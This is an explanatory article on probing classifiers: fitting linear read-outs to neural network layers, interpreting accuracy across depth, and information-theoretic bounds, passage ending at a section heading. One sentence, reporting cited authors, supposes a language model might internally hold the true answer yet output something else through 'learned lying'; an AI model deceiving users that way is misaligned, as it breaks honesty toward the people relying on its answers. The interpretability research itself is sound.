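# Decoding Information from the Layers of a Neural Network, and Its Limits as Evidence of Computation

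## How a variable is decoded from a layer

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network holds partway through its calculations. A researcher runs many examples through the network, records the numbers it computes at one layer, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict some property of each example from those numbers alone. The small model is called a probe (some papers say decoder or read-out), and its decoding accuracy is the share of new examples it gets right. Researchers have probed networks that sort photographs, translate sentences and write text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

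Researchers routinely get such an accuracy but disagree about what it is evidence of. Much of the disagreement comes from small choices in the procedure.

### Layers and layer states

A neural network is a long calculation divided into stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and passes the new list on. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are good. Researchers keep the weights fixed, or *frozen*, when they probe a network, so that it doesn't change while they measure it.

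The *layer state* is the set of numbers at one layer for one input. Its usual symbol is h, and the individual numbers are usually called activations. In an image classifier, the state is typically a grid with a short list of numbers for each patch of the image.

A language model has a separate state at each layer for every token in its text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each state is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model starts with one vector per token, and every layer updates all of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers. If the starting vectors count as layer 0, a twelve-token sentence produces 29 × 12 = 348 vectors, or slightly over a million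 numbers, and the researcher has to choose which vectors to give the probe.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers have residual connections. This means that a layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part of a layer brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Barez and colleagues write the state at any depth as the original token vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. All states therefore have the same number of dimensions, and whatever an early layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This is why a variable can remain decodable many layers after the network first computed it.

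### Choosing a variable and recording the states

The running example of a probed variable, Z, is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. In "The letters from the bank arrive on Monday", the subject, "letters", is plural, so the verb is "arrive", not "arrives", even though the nearer noun, "bank", is singular. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that number has only two values in English, singular and plural, and that a model needs it to choose the right verb form.

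The next step is to label sentences with the variable. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to label sentences from a corpus of books. They assembled 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for the final test, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. One author then checked 200 test sentences by hand and judged the parser right on 88% of them. A probe is scored on whether it agrees with the labels, even where they are wrong. One network in the comparison had been trained to reproduce the same parser's output, and the probe reached 95.1% on its states. Conneau and colleagues attributed the excess over 88% to the network having copied the parser's mistakes.

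Next the researcher runs every sentence through the frozen network and saves the layer states. Which token's state to use depends on the property. For properties of a single word, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) takes the state at the last piece of that word. For properties of a whole text, *It's How You Ask* (2026) averages the states over all the tokens. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, the state at "The" cannot depend on the later word "letters", so a probe placed there could only guess from whatever "The" suggests.

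The choice of position can also change what a result seems to show. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) studied BERT, a 2018 language model in which the state at each word depends on the words before and after it. They found the encoding of subject number at the subject's position in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb's position in the last layer. A researcher who decoded only from the subject's position could see accuracy fall in later layers and report that the network had dropped the information, when it had moved to other positions.

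### Fitting the probe

The standard probe is linear. It computes one score for each possible value of Z, each score being a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

If Z has K values and the state has d numbers, W is a table of K × d weights and b is a list of K constants. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. For subject number in the Llama model, the probe has 2 × 3,072 weights and 2 constants, or 6,146 adjustable numbers, compared with about three billion in the model itself. The method also works for variables with more than two values. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses probes that identify a sentence's subject from 77 candidates and its verb from five, based on a single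 vector for the sentence.

Suppose a layer state has only two numbers, h = (2, −1), the weights are (1, −0.5) for "plural" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "singular", and both constants are zero. The plural score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the singular score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Softmax gives plural a probability of e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^−1.5), or about 0.98. The probe answers "plural" whenever the plural score is larger, which here means whenever 1.5h₁ − h₂ is above zero. The states that meet this condition lie on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible states. With 3,072 activations instead of two, the line becomes a flat boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a linear probe can succeed only to the extent that such a boundary separates the plural sentences from the singular ones.

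The researcher chooses weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(z) over the training examples, where p(z) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label z. If the sentence in the toy case is labelled "plural", it contributes −log 0.98, or about 0.02. If it is labelled "singular", it contributes about 4.02, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

This minimisation is a convex problem, meaning that the loss, as a function of W and b, has the shape of a bowl. Writing s for the list of scores Wh + b, the loss on one example is

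log(Σₖ exp(sₖ)) − s_z

The scores depend linearly on W and b, because h is a fixed list of numbers once the network is frozen. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the scores, and subtracting one of the scores and averaging over examples keep it convex. The loss is therefore convex in W and b. It has no local minimum above the global one where the search could get stuck, so two researchers with the same states and labels should arrive at the same loss wherever they start. For Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, this is a large part of the appeal, since the result then depends on the layer and hardly at all on luck in the fitting. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the loss keeps approaching zero as the weights grow, so researchers often add a small penalty on large weights to give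 the loss a minimum at finite weights. Li and Subramani use a closely related probe, fitted by ridge regression, a penalised least-squares method whose best weights are given by a formula.

The network's weights must stay fixed while the probe is fitted. Training algorithms use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. If the probe's gradient flowed back into the network, the algorithm would adjust the network's weights to make subject number easier to read, and the researcher would be measuring information that fitting the probe had added. Alain and Bengio block the gradient with one line of code. Saving the states to disk and fitting the probe afterwards has the same effect.

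Each layer gets its own probe, with its own W and b, because the fifth activation at layer 3 may not represent the same thing as the fifth activation at layer 20. Probes on image networks can get very large. Some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million activations, and a probe on all the activations in one of these layers would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore fitted their probes for this network on a random subset of the activations, using the same subset every time.

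### Held-out accuracy and chance

A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions can almost always perfectly separate 3,000 or fewer sentences however they are labelled, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on the sentences used for fitting therefore means very little, so researchers report accuracy on sentences held out from fitting. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation. In the usual form, which Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025) describe in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, researchers split the data into K parts, fit on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

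Two sets with no sentences in common may still share subject nouns. If "letters" is a subject in both, a probe can classify it correctly by storing a list of plural nouns. Conneau and colleagues therefore allowed no subject noun to appear in more than one of their sets.

The probe's accuracy is then compared with a baseline, which should at least be chance. This is 50% for two equally common labels. If some labels are more common than others, it is the score from always giving the most common answer. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) had probes sort sentences into eight length bands. The baseline was 20.1%, so an accuracy of 45% was well above it, though it would be poor for a two-way question. The size of the test set also matters. On 10,000 independent two-way examples, the accuracy of pure guessing typically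 differs from 50% by about half a percentage point, so 52% would be a real but weak effect. On 100 examples, the typical difference is about five points, so guessing could easily produce 52%.

Repeating this procedure at every layer and plotting accuracy against depth gives the *layer profile*. *It's How You Ask* reports a recent one for whether a text's wording is of a kind associated with women or with men. In the Llama model, the probe's accuracy was at chance (about 0.50) at layer 0, reached 0.962 at layer 1, peaked at 0.988 at layer 5 and stayed above 0.96 through the last layer. For inflection, which includes whether a noun is singular or plural, Li and Subramani report linear-probe accuracies of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 in English at nearly every depth.

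### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists used much the same method on brain scans well before anyone applied it to language models. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, a person is scanned while looking at, for example, two kinds of striped image. The researcher treats the activity in each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) as one number in a list, fits a linear classifier to some of the trials and tests it on the rest. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe an early success by Haxby and colleagues, who could tell from such patterns whether people were looking at faces, even after excluding the region thought to specialise in them. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probes essentially equivalent to this method. Probes have better data, though, because a network's activations can all be copied exactly, while a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

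In machine learning, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2010), in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, recorded a network's states at every layer for 10,000 images of handwritten digits held out from its training. They then measured how complex a model had to be to recognise the digits from each layer's states, controlling its complexity by giving it only the leading few components of the data. Alain and Bengio, who cite a 2011 version of this work, instead trained a softmax classifier on each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and found that the probes' accuracy in image classifiers rose almost steadily with depth.

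Language researchers arrived at the idea in parallel. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the first such studies appeared in 2015 and examined vectors for single words. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a translation network for grammatical properties, while Ettinger and colleagues, and separately Adi and colleagues, probed vectors for whole sentences. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues put together a standard set of ten probing tasks, including subject number. That year, Giulianelli and colleagues also decoded subject number from the states of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

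In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks on spelled-out sums such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" and wrote down two procedures that would solve them. One works out each bracket separately, so it holds 8 when it reaches "three". The other keeps a running total for the whole expression and holds 2 at the same word. They probed for both sets of intermediate values, and the results fit the running total better. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the networks follow a strategy of that kind, which is a much stronger claim than that a number can be decoded from the networks' states.

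### Four claims behind one number

Early papers often did not distinguish such claims. Belinkov finds that papers describe good probe results as showing a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the term. The same problem occurs in neuroscience, where Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from what one can decode to what the brain represents the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is false.

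Suppose that a probe for subject number scores 95% on held-out sentences at layer 12 of some language model. A reader might take this to support any of four claims:

1. Subject number is *present* in the layer. The layer state has non-zero mutual information with it, which is to say that the state carries some information about subject number, whatever decoder one would need to extract it.
2. Subject number is *accessible*. A probe from a stated family, usually the linear ones, can predict it from the state.
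3. The accuracy is *due to the layer and its training*. It does not come from what the probe itself picked up from the labelled examples, or from features of the input that even an untrained network would pass along.
4. The network *uses* subject number as held in this layer. Changing that information, and nothing else, would change the network's output or its later computation, for instance from "arrive" to "arrives".

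Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for establishing that information is present, but not for claiming that the model uses it.

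## Decoding accuracy from layer to layer

Researchers usually read a layer profile as a record of what happens to the variable as it passes through the network. They take rising accuracy to mean that the layers are extracting the variable from the input, level accuracy to mean that they are passing it along, and falling accuracy to mean that they are discarding it. These interpretations are often reasonable, but each pattern has other possible explanations, some of which have nothing to do with the network.

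### Rising profiles

The classic rising profile comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Alain and Bengio probed its layers for those same classes. Probe error (one minus accuracy) was 0.99 on the raw pixels, barely better than the 0.999 expected from random guessing. It was 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. Error rose only once, by 0.01, between the seventh and eighth blocks. Seventeen probes on Inception v3, fitted after about two weeks of its training, gave a similarly smooth profile.

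The regularity of the rise surprised Alain and Bengio. A layer computes its state from what earlier layers pass to it, so it cannot add information about the class (the data processing inequality). Training does not require steady improvement either, because the loss measures only the output, and any help it gives to a linear classifier at the tenth block is a by-product. They concluded that accuracy rises because the layers put information that was already there into a more usable form. The pixels contain all the information the network receives about an image, but a linear probe on them reaches only 1% accuracy.

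Some of the rise in accuracy may come from the probes. A ResNet-50 state is a grid with many channels (numbers per grid cell). To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel, reducing it to one number. Pixels have only three channels, for red, green and blue, so pooling would leave the input probe with three numbers per photograph, while the last block has 2,048 channels. A linear probe for 1,000 classes would then have 4,000 adjustable numbers at the input and 2,049,000 at the last block. Width cannot explain the fall in error from 0.77 at the eighth block to 0.51 at the thirteenth, because the width stays at 1,024 between them. The drop from 0.51 to 0.41 at the fourteenth block is harder to interpret because the width doubles there, and the 0.99 at the input may mostly reflect how little anyone can tell about a photograph from three numbers.

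Accuracy can also rise because the network is preparing its output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer language model, and probed the state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. For the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, one probe predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. Accuracy climbed with depth and reached 89.4% at layer 28. At that layer, the probe was largely detecting the next word. Nearly all the refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the top ten output tokens that the probe's weights pointed to were all versions of "as". The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model gradually works out that it doesn't know the answer.

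When probe accuracy fails to rise with depth as expected, it can reveal a fault in the network. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, deliberately making it too deep to train in the normal way, and added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half. The network trained successfully, and its loss showed no sign of a problem. However, probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, although the weights there were not zero. The second half had learned the task without using the first. It is generally risky to infer from a linear probe's failure that the network gets nothing from a layer, but the skip connection supports that inference here because it gave the second half direct access to the input.

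### Falling profiles

To test whether a network discards information irrelevant to its task, a researcher has to know which information is relevant. That is difficult with photographs, where shape, colour and texture are correlated. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used generated images in which such properties vary independently. Each "Trifeature" image contains one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Each "Navon" image shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter, where the large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

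They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, to classify images by one property and ignore the rest. In the validation images, the irrelevant properties had values absent from training, so a network that classified colours was tested on new shapes. They then froze each network and fitted linear probes for all the properties at its upper layers, and did the same with the networks before training. Chance accuracy was 14.3% for Trifeature, which had seven classes per task, and 4.3% for Navon, which had 23.

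After training, the property a network had learned to classify was easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at ceiling. The other properties were harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. In AlexNet, accuracy for these irrelevant properties was highest at the last convolutional layer and fell through the two fully connected layers that followed, as one would expect if the network filters out irrelevant detail.

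However, accuracy for every property also fell through the same layers in the untrained AlexNet, which has random weights and so has not learned to filter anything out. Probes identified the Navon letters more than 60% of the time at its last convolutional layer, and less often at each later layer. Width is again a plausible cause. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes, to 95 units for Navon and only 29 for Trifeature, while the convolutional layer before them has thousands of activations. They left the effect of width as an open question. Comparing the trained and untrained networks at the same layer, where the width is equal, therefore gives stronger evidence that training suppresses irrelevant properties, and the decline across layers adds little to it.

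Even when training does suppress a property, that property may still be relevant to the task. In another experiment, shape and colour always went together in training, so either one alone could predict the label perfectly. Colour was then almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was much less so, and at two layers it was harder to decode than before training.

In language models, accuracy at one token position may also fall because the information has moved to another, as in the earlier example of subject number in BERT.

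### Profiles that peak in the middle

Many accuracy profiles from language models rise, peak somewhere in the middle and then decline. The best-known case is probably the truth of a statement. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler trained classifiers to detect lies from the states that true and false statements produce. At layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, their method classified unseen statements with 94% accuracy, after some extra processing of the states. Keller and Eisenmann report that the middle layers were the most predictive, and infer that the model extracts the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers. They write that the information is then either lost or no longer linearly separable.

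Later studies have repeatedly found peaks in the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports them for true and false statements in every model and dataset it covers, with four kinds of probe, and describes them as consistent with earlier findings that intermediate layers encode richer meaning. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a completely reversed one. For Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark of misleading questions, the score peaked at about 0.914 near block 14. Across models, the best layers ranged from 40% to 90% of the way through the network, so some were close to the end.

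The usual explanation is that early layers have not yet combined the words into a meaning, and late layers are mainly involved in predicting the next token. But the location of the peak depends heavily on the examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine kinds of statement. For simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. Truth became decodable much later for sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements that require counting, such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. This model seems to have no single depth at which it represents truth.

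The early probes also hadn't learned quite what their labels suggested. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on the simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes systematically classified true statements as false and false ones as true.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the layer state contains only the product tp. A truth probe is then always right on affirmative statements, where tp equals t, but always wrong on negated ones, where tp equals −t. The product is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, with or without a "not", so a network could produce it just by registering that "Paris" and "France" belong together.

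By the middle layers, probes fitted on affirmative statements handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that flips with negation and how much lay along a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were about 0.33 each, and deeper in the network the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that Bürger and colleagues studied the model at a transitional stage. The transition doesn't show up in the accuracy for simple affirmative statements, which was nearly perfect throughout.

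A peak can also be too shallow to interpret. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for whether the model's coming answer would be correct did best at layer 18, with 82.4%. But the standard deviation between cross-validation folds was about three points, and Kazei notes that layers from 10 to 28 came within that distance of the peak, so these data can't distinguish a peak from a plateau. On the 153 questions about obscure facts, layer 7 did best, and the layers within one standard deviation of it ranged from 1 to 28. A classifier given only the question's features, including its subject area and expected difficulty, reached 80.0%, so the network's activations added little even at the main peak.

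### Flat profiles and saturation

When decoding accuracy is about the same at many layers, researchers usually infer that an early layer computed the variable and later layers preserved it. A transformer's residual connections make this plausible, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum that runs through the layers as a shared memory. But information can stay in that memory even if no later layer reads it.

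A flat profile may also mean that the variable was too easy to predict. Another of Kazei's probes predicted whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Its accuracy rose early, peaked at 98.2% and stayed high. But nearly all such questions include a year, and a classifier given simple features of the text scored 95.2%, so the network had little to compute.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a less extreme case. It used probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict whether a prompt would lead the model into an unusual kind of response, which the paper calls derailing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. As a control, the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never derailed reached 0.72. Prompts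 that cause derailing tend to be ambiguous, and any competent model will represent that ambiguity. Only the 14 points above 0.72 therefore need an explanation specific to the large model, and the paper concedes that some of this difference may come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail.

When a profile is near 100%, accuracy has little room to differ between layers. On an artificial benchmark in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, several late blocks all had an AUROC of 1.000. The "peak" for Llama moved from around block 14 to block 28 only because one of the tied blocks had to be chosen.

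In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model, through the first 36,000 steps of training. The probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000 the mean accuracy over all layers was about 95%, and it hardly changed afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the states and measured how much was needed to bring each probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers required much more noise than early ones, and the amount required kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

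Most of that was an artefact of scale. Suppose a probe reads one number, which is +1 or −1 at an early layer and +10 or −10 at a late one. Both layers give 100% accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 cuts accuracy to 69% at the early layer and barely changes it at the late one. But if everything in the late layer is ten times larger, a fair comparison needs noise ten times larger too, which also cuts the late layer's accuracy to 69%. In OLMo-2, the typical size of the activations grew about eightfold with depth. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the advantage of late over early layers shrank from a factor of between 7 and 15 to about 2, and the noise tolerance stayed nearly constant over the later part of training.

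A second, harder set of sentence pairs was more informative. In each pair the verb stayed the same and the moral difference depended on context, as with lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Mean accuracy on these pairs was about 77%, and accuracy was highest in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 10. Accuracy had varied little across layers on the earlier pairs because most of them could be classified from single words.

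### What makes layers hard to compare

Width, pooling and the scale of activations can all distort the profile of accuracy across layers. Standardising each activation before fitting the probe removes the differences in scale. These differences affect probes as well as noise tests, because a fixed penalty on large weights constrains the probe less at a layer with large activations, where small weights are enough to produce a confident score.

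Taking a random subset of activations gives each probe the same number of inputs, but not the same share of its layer. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 activations per layer in Inception v3. Some layers had only about 4,000 activations, so their probes received about a quarter of them. One layer had 426,320, and its probe received about 0.23%. A small sample will capture most of the relevant information if the layer spreads it over many activations, but will probably miss it if it is in only a few. Since Inception's first layers are among the largest, the sampling alone could produce some of the rise in accuracy with depth. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that it gave certain layers an "unfair advantage" and that they had found no fair alternative. They were somewhat reassured that 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 activations.

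In a language model every layer has the same width, and the choice of token position matters more. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave several small models multi-step arithmetic problems, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one in some prompts, and used probes to detect the error. At the last token, AUROC was exactly 0.500 at layer 0 in every model and rose by between 0.38 and 0.41 at layer 1. At layer 0, the state of the last token depends only on that token, which is the same whether or not the prompt contains an error, so no probe could have done better than chance. Layer 1 is the first layer at which attention can bring in information from the wrong number, so the jump alone doesn't show that layer 1 detects arithmetical errors. When Goel and colleagues instead averaged the states over all tokens, the average included the wrong number's state from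 layer 0 onward, and even shallow layers were informative.

The last difficulty is that reporting only the best of 29 probes usually overstates accuracy. Even if all the layers are equally good, the highest of 29 noisy scores will usually be above their average. Kazei warns that this bias can explain a margin of a couple of points over a baseline.

### From a profile to a computation

Keller and Eisenmann draw a conclusion about computation from the truth probes. If the truth of a statement is decodable by the middle layers, they argue, then the model has already determined it there. So when the model gives a wrong answer, it may be that it had the right one and a later layer produced something else, perhaps because of biased training data or learned lying. Arguments of this form have three premises:

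1. Decoding accuracy tracks the information in the layer.
2. Differences in accuracy between layers come from the layers, and not from the probes or the data.
3. What a probe can decode is what the network works with.

The first premise is false if "information" means mutual information, as it does in the definition of *present*. ResNet-50's later blocks cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do, yet accuracy rises from 1% to 69%. The premise is much more plausible for information that is *accessible* to a linear probe, but then a fall in the profile no longer implies that the network has lost information. The information may only have become less accessible, and Keller and Eisenmann leave both possibilities open for the late layers of Llama. A probe can also do well by using something that merely coincides with the variable in the data, like the product tp in the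 early layers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues argue more generally that probes on single layers pick up patterns in the wording and miss the structure of the reasoning.

The second premise is more reliable for language models than for image classifiers, since all the probes have the same number of inputs and are given the same sentences. It can still fail, because probes learn from their labelled examples as well as from the layer. The ranking of two layers can reverse once researchers subtract what a probe could have learned from the examples alone.

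Even if both premises hold, the third is a separate claim that better probes or larger datasets would not establish. Goel and colleagues' probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 at the best layer of every model. Among prompts with an error, though, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models may still have used the information, because the probe's score may simply be high for all such prompts. But the probes' accuracy at detecting errors did not show what determines whether a model recovers from one.

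Hermann and Lampinen tested the premise more directly, with small networks whose inputs were 32 zeros and ones. Half of the input carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, based on XOR (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), which requires a multi-layer network. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50%, which made it useless, to 100%. Even when the easy feature was useless, a probe on the last hidden layer could decode it fairly accurately, and could recover the value of a single irrelevant input about 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only in networks that relied on it, as confirmed by tests in which the easy feature was uninformative. Decoding a feature was therefore good evidence that the network used it if the network had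 to compute that feature, but poor evidence if the feature would survive almost any processing. If that pattern holds more widely, the third premise is most credible for variables that no linear probe could read from the input.

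## Whether a layer still contains the information

The weakest of the four claims is that a layer contains any information about the variable. Whether this is true doesn't depend on any probe, so researchers can prove results about it that no number of probes could establish. One of these results implies that, in most language models, nearly every layer contains nearly all the information about the prompt.

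### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. If Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Subject number has an entropy of 1 bit if half the sentences have plural subjects, and 0.47 bits if only a tenth do. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty left for someone who sees the layer state h and knows exactly how likely each value of Z is, given that state. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

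I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The mutual information between a layer's state and a variable Z is zero if the two are statistically independent, and it equals H(Z), the entropy of Z, if the state determines Z. Suppose Z is the subject's number, singular and plural are equally common, and every state makes one of them 90% likely. The entropy of Z is then 1 bit, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once the state is known, so the layer contains 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number.

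Mutual information depends only on how often states and values occur together, not on how far apart the states are. Multiplying every state by ten, or scrambling the states by any reversible procedure, therefore leaves it unchanged.

### Why information cannot grow with depth

Let h be the state of one layer and h′ the state of the next. The information that the two states together contain about Z adds up in either order:

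I(Z; h, h′) = I(Z;h) + I(Z;h′|h)

I(Z; h, h′) = I(Z;h′) + I(Z;h|h′)

The conditional terms measure what one state adds for someone who already knows the other. The network computes h′ from h and nothing else, so h′ adds nothing and I(Z;h′|h) is zero. The other conditional term cannot be negative. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives

I(Z;h) ≥ I(Z;h′)

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) applies the data processing inequality to the successive layers of a network. From each layer to the next, information about the input and about the label can only stay the same or fall.

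Both outcomes occur in a small network. Its inputs a and b are independent fair bits, and its hidden layer computes h₁ = relu(a + b) and h₂ = relu(a + b − 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs and the hidden state both determine a XOR b, so each contains 1 bit of information about it. But half the time the hidden state is (1, 0), which leaves a equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rest of the time, the hidden state determines a. The remaining uncertainty about a is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits, so information about a drops from 1 bit to 0.5. The best possible decoder of a from the hidden state is right 75% of the time, and no decoder reading a later layer can do better, because the network has merged two inputs that differ in a.

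The inequality requires h to include everything that the next layer receives. In a transformer, the states at all token positions together meet this condition, since they already include what the residual connections carry. In Alain and Bengio's 128-layer digit classifier, the bypassed layers alone did not meet it, because the second half of the network also received a copy of the input.

The information in part of a layer can increase with depth. For example, the input a alone contains no information about a XOR b, while h₁ alone contains the full bit. A single token position also gains information when attention brings it in from other positions, as with the planted errors in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Most layer profiles of language models come from a single position, so a rise can reflect more information at that position as well as a more usable format.

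### What a probe's loss can prove

Nobody can compute I(Z;h) directly for a large network, because that requires the true probability of each value of Z given each state. A probe supplies an approximation, q(z|h), of the true probability p(z|h). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show what follows. For any example,

−log q(z|h) = −log p(z|h) + log [p(z|h) / q(z|h)]

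Averaged over examples, the left side is the probe's cross-entropy loss and the first term on the right is H(Z|h). The last term becomes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(Z|h), and

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

Pimentel and colleagues trained multi-layer probes to predict parts of speech from the states of a multilingual version of BERT. For English, the entropy of the labels was 3.61 bits and the loss on test data was 0.23 bits, so the states contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, apart from sampling error.

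The bound can show that information is present but not that it is absent, because the divergence term may account for all of a probe's loss. A probe that always answers "50% singular, 50% plural" has a loss of 1 bit at any layer of any network, which gives a lower bound of zero. An overconfident probe can have a loss above 1 bit, which gives a negative bound. In Basque, vectors that depended only on the word gave a higher estimate than BERT's states, 2.88 bits against 2.81, although the states should contain at least as much information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data.

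Accuracy, too, can prove that information is present but not that it is absent. If Z and h were independent, no function of h could beat always guessing the most common answer on new examples, so held-out accuracy reliably above that level proves that some information is present. Accuracy at chance may only mean that the probe was the wrong kind or was trained on too few examples. Proving absence takes an argument about the network itself, for example that a token's state at layer 0 cannot depend on any other token.

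### If every sentence has its own state

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the question of presence has a known answer. Suppose that BERT never gives the same states to two different sentences. Some function, BERT⁻¹, then recovers the sentence s from its states, and applying the data processing inequality twice gives

I(Z;s) ≥ I(Z;BERT(s)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(s))) = I(Z;s)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's states contain exactly as much information about Z as the sentence does, whatever Z is. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine their grammar, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract.

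The argument assumes that each input produces a unique state. One defense of this assumption is that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would almost surely never coincide. But a network doesn't draw its states at random. The two-bit network has a whole plane of possible states for its four inputs and still maps two of them to the same state.

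### A proof for language models

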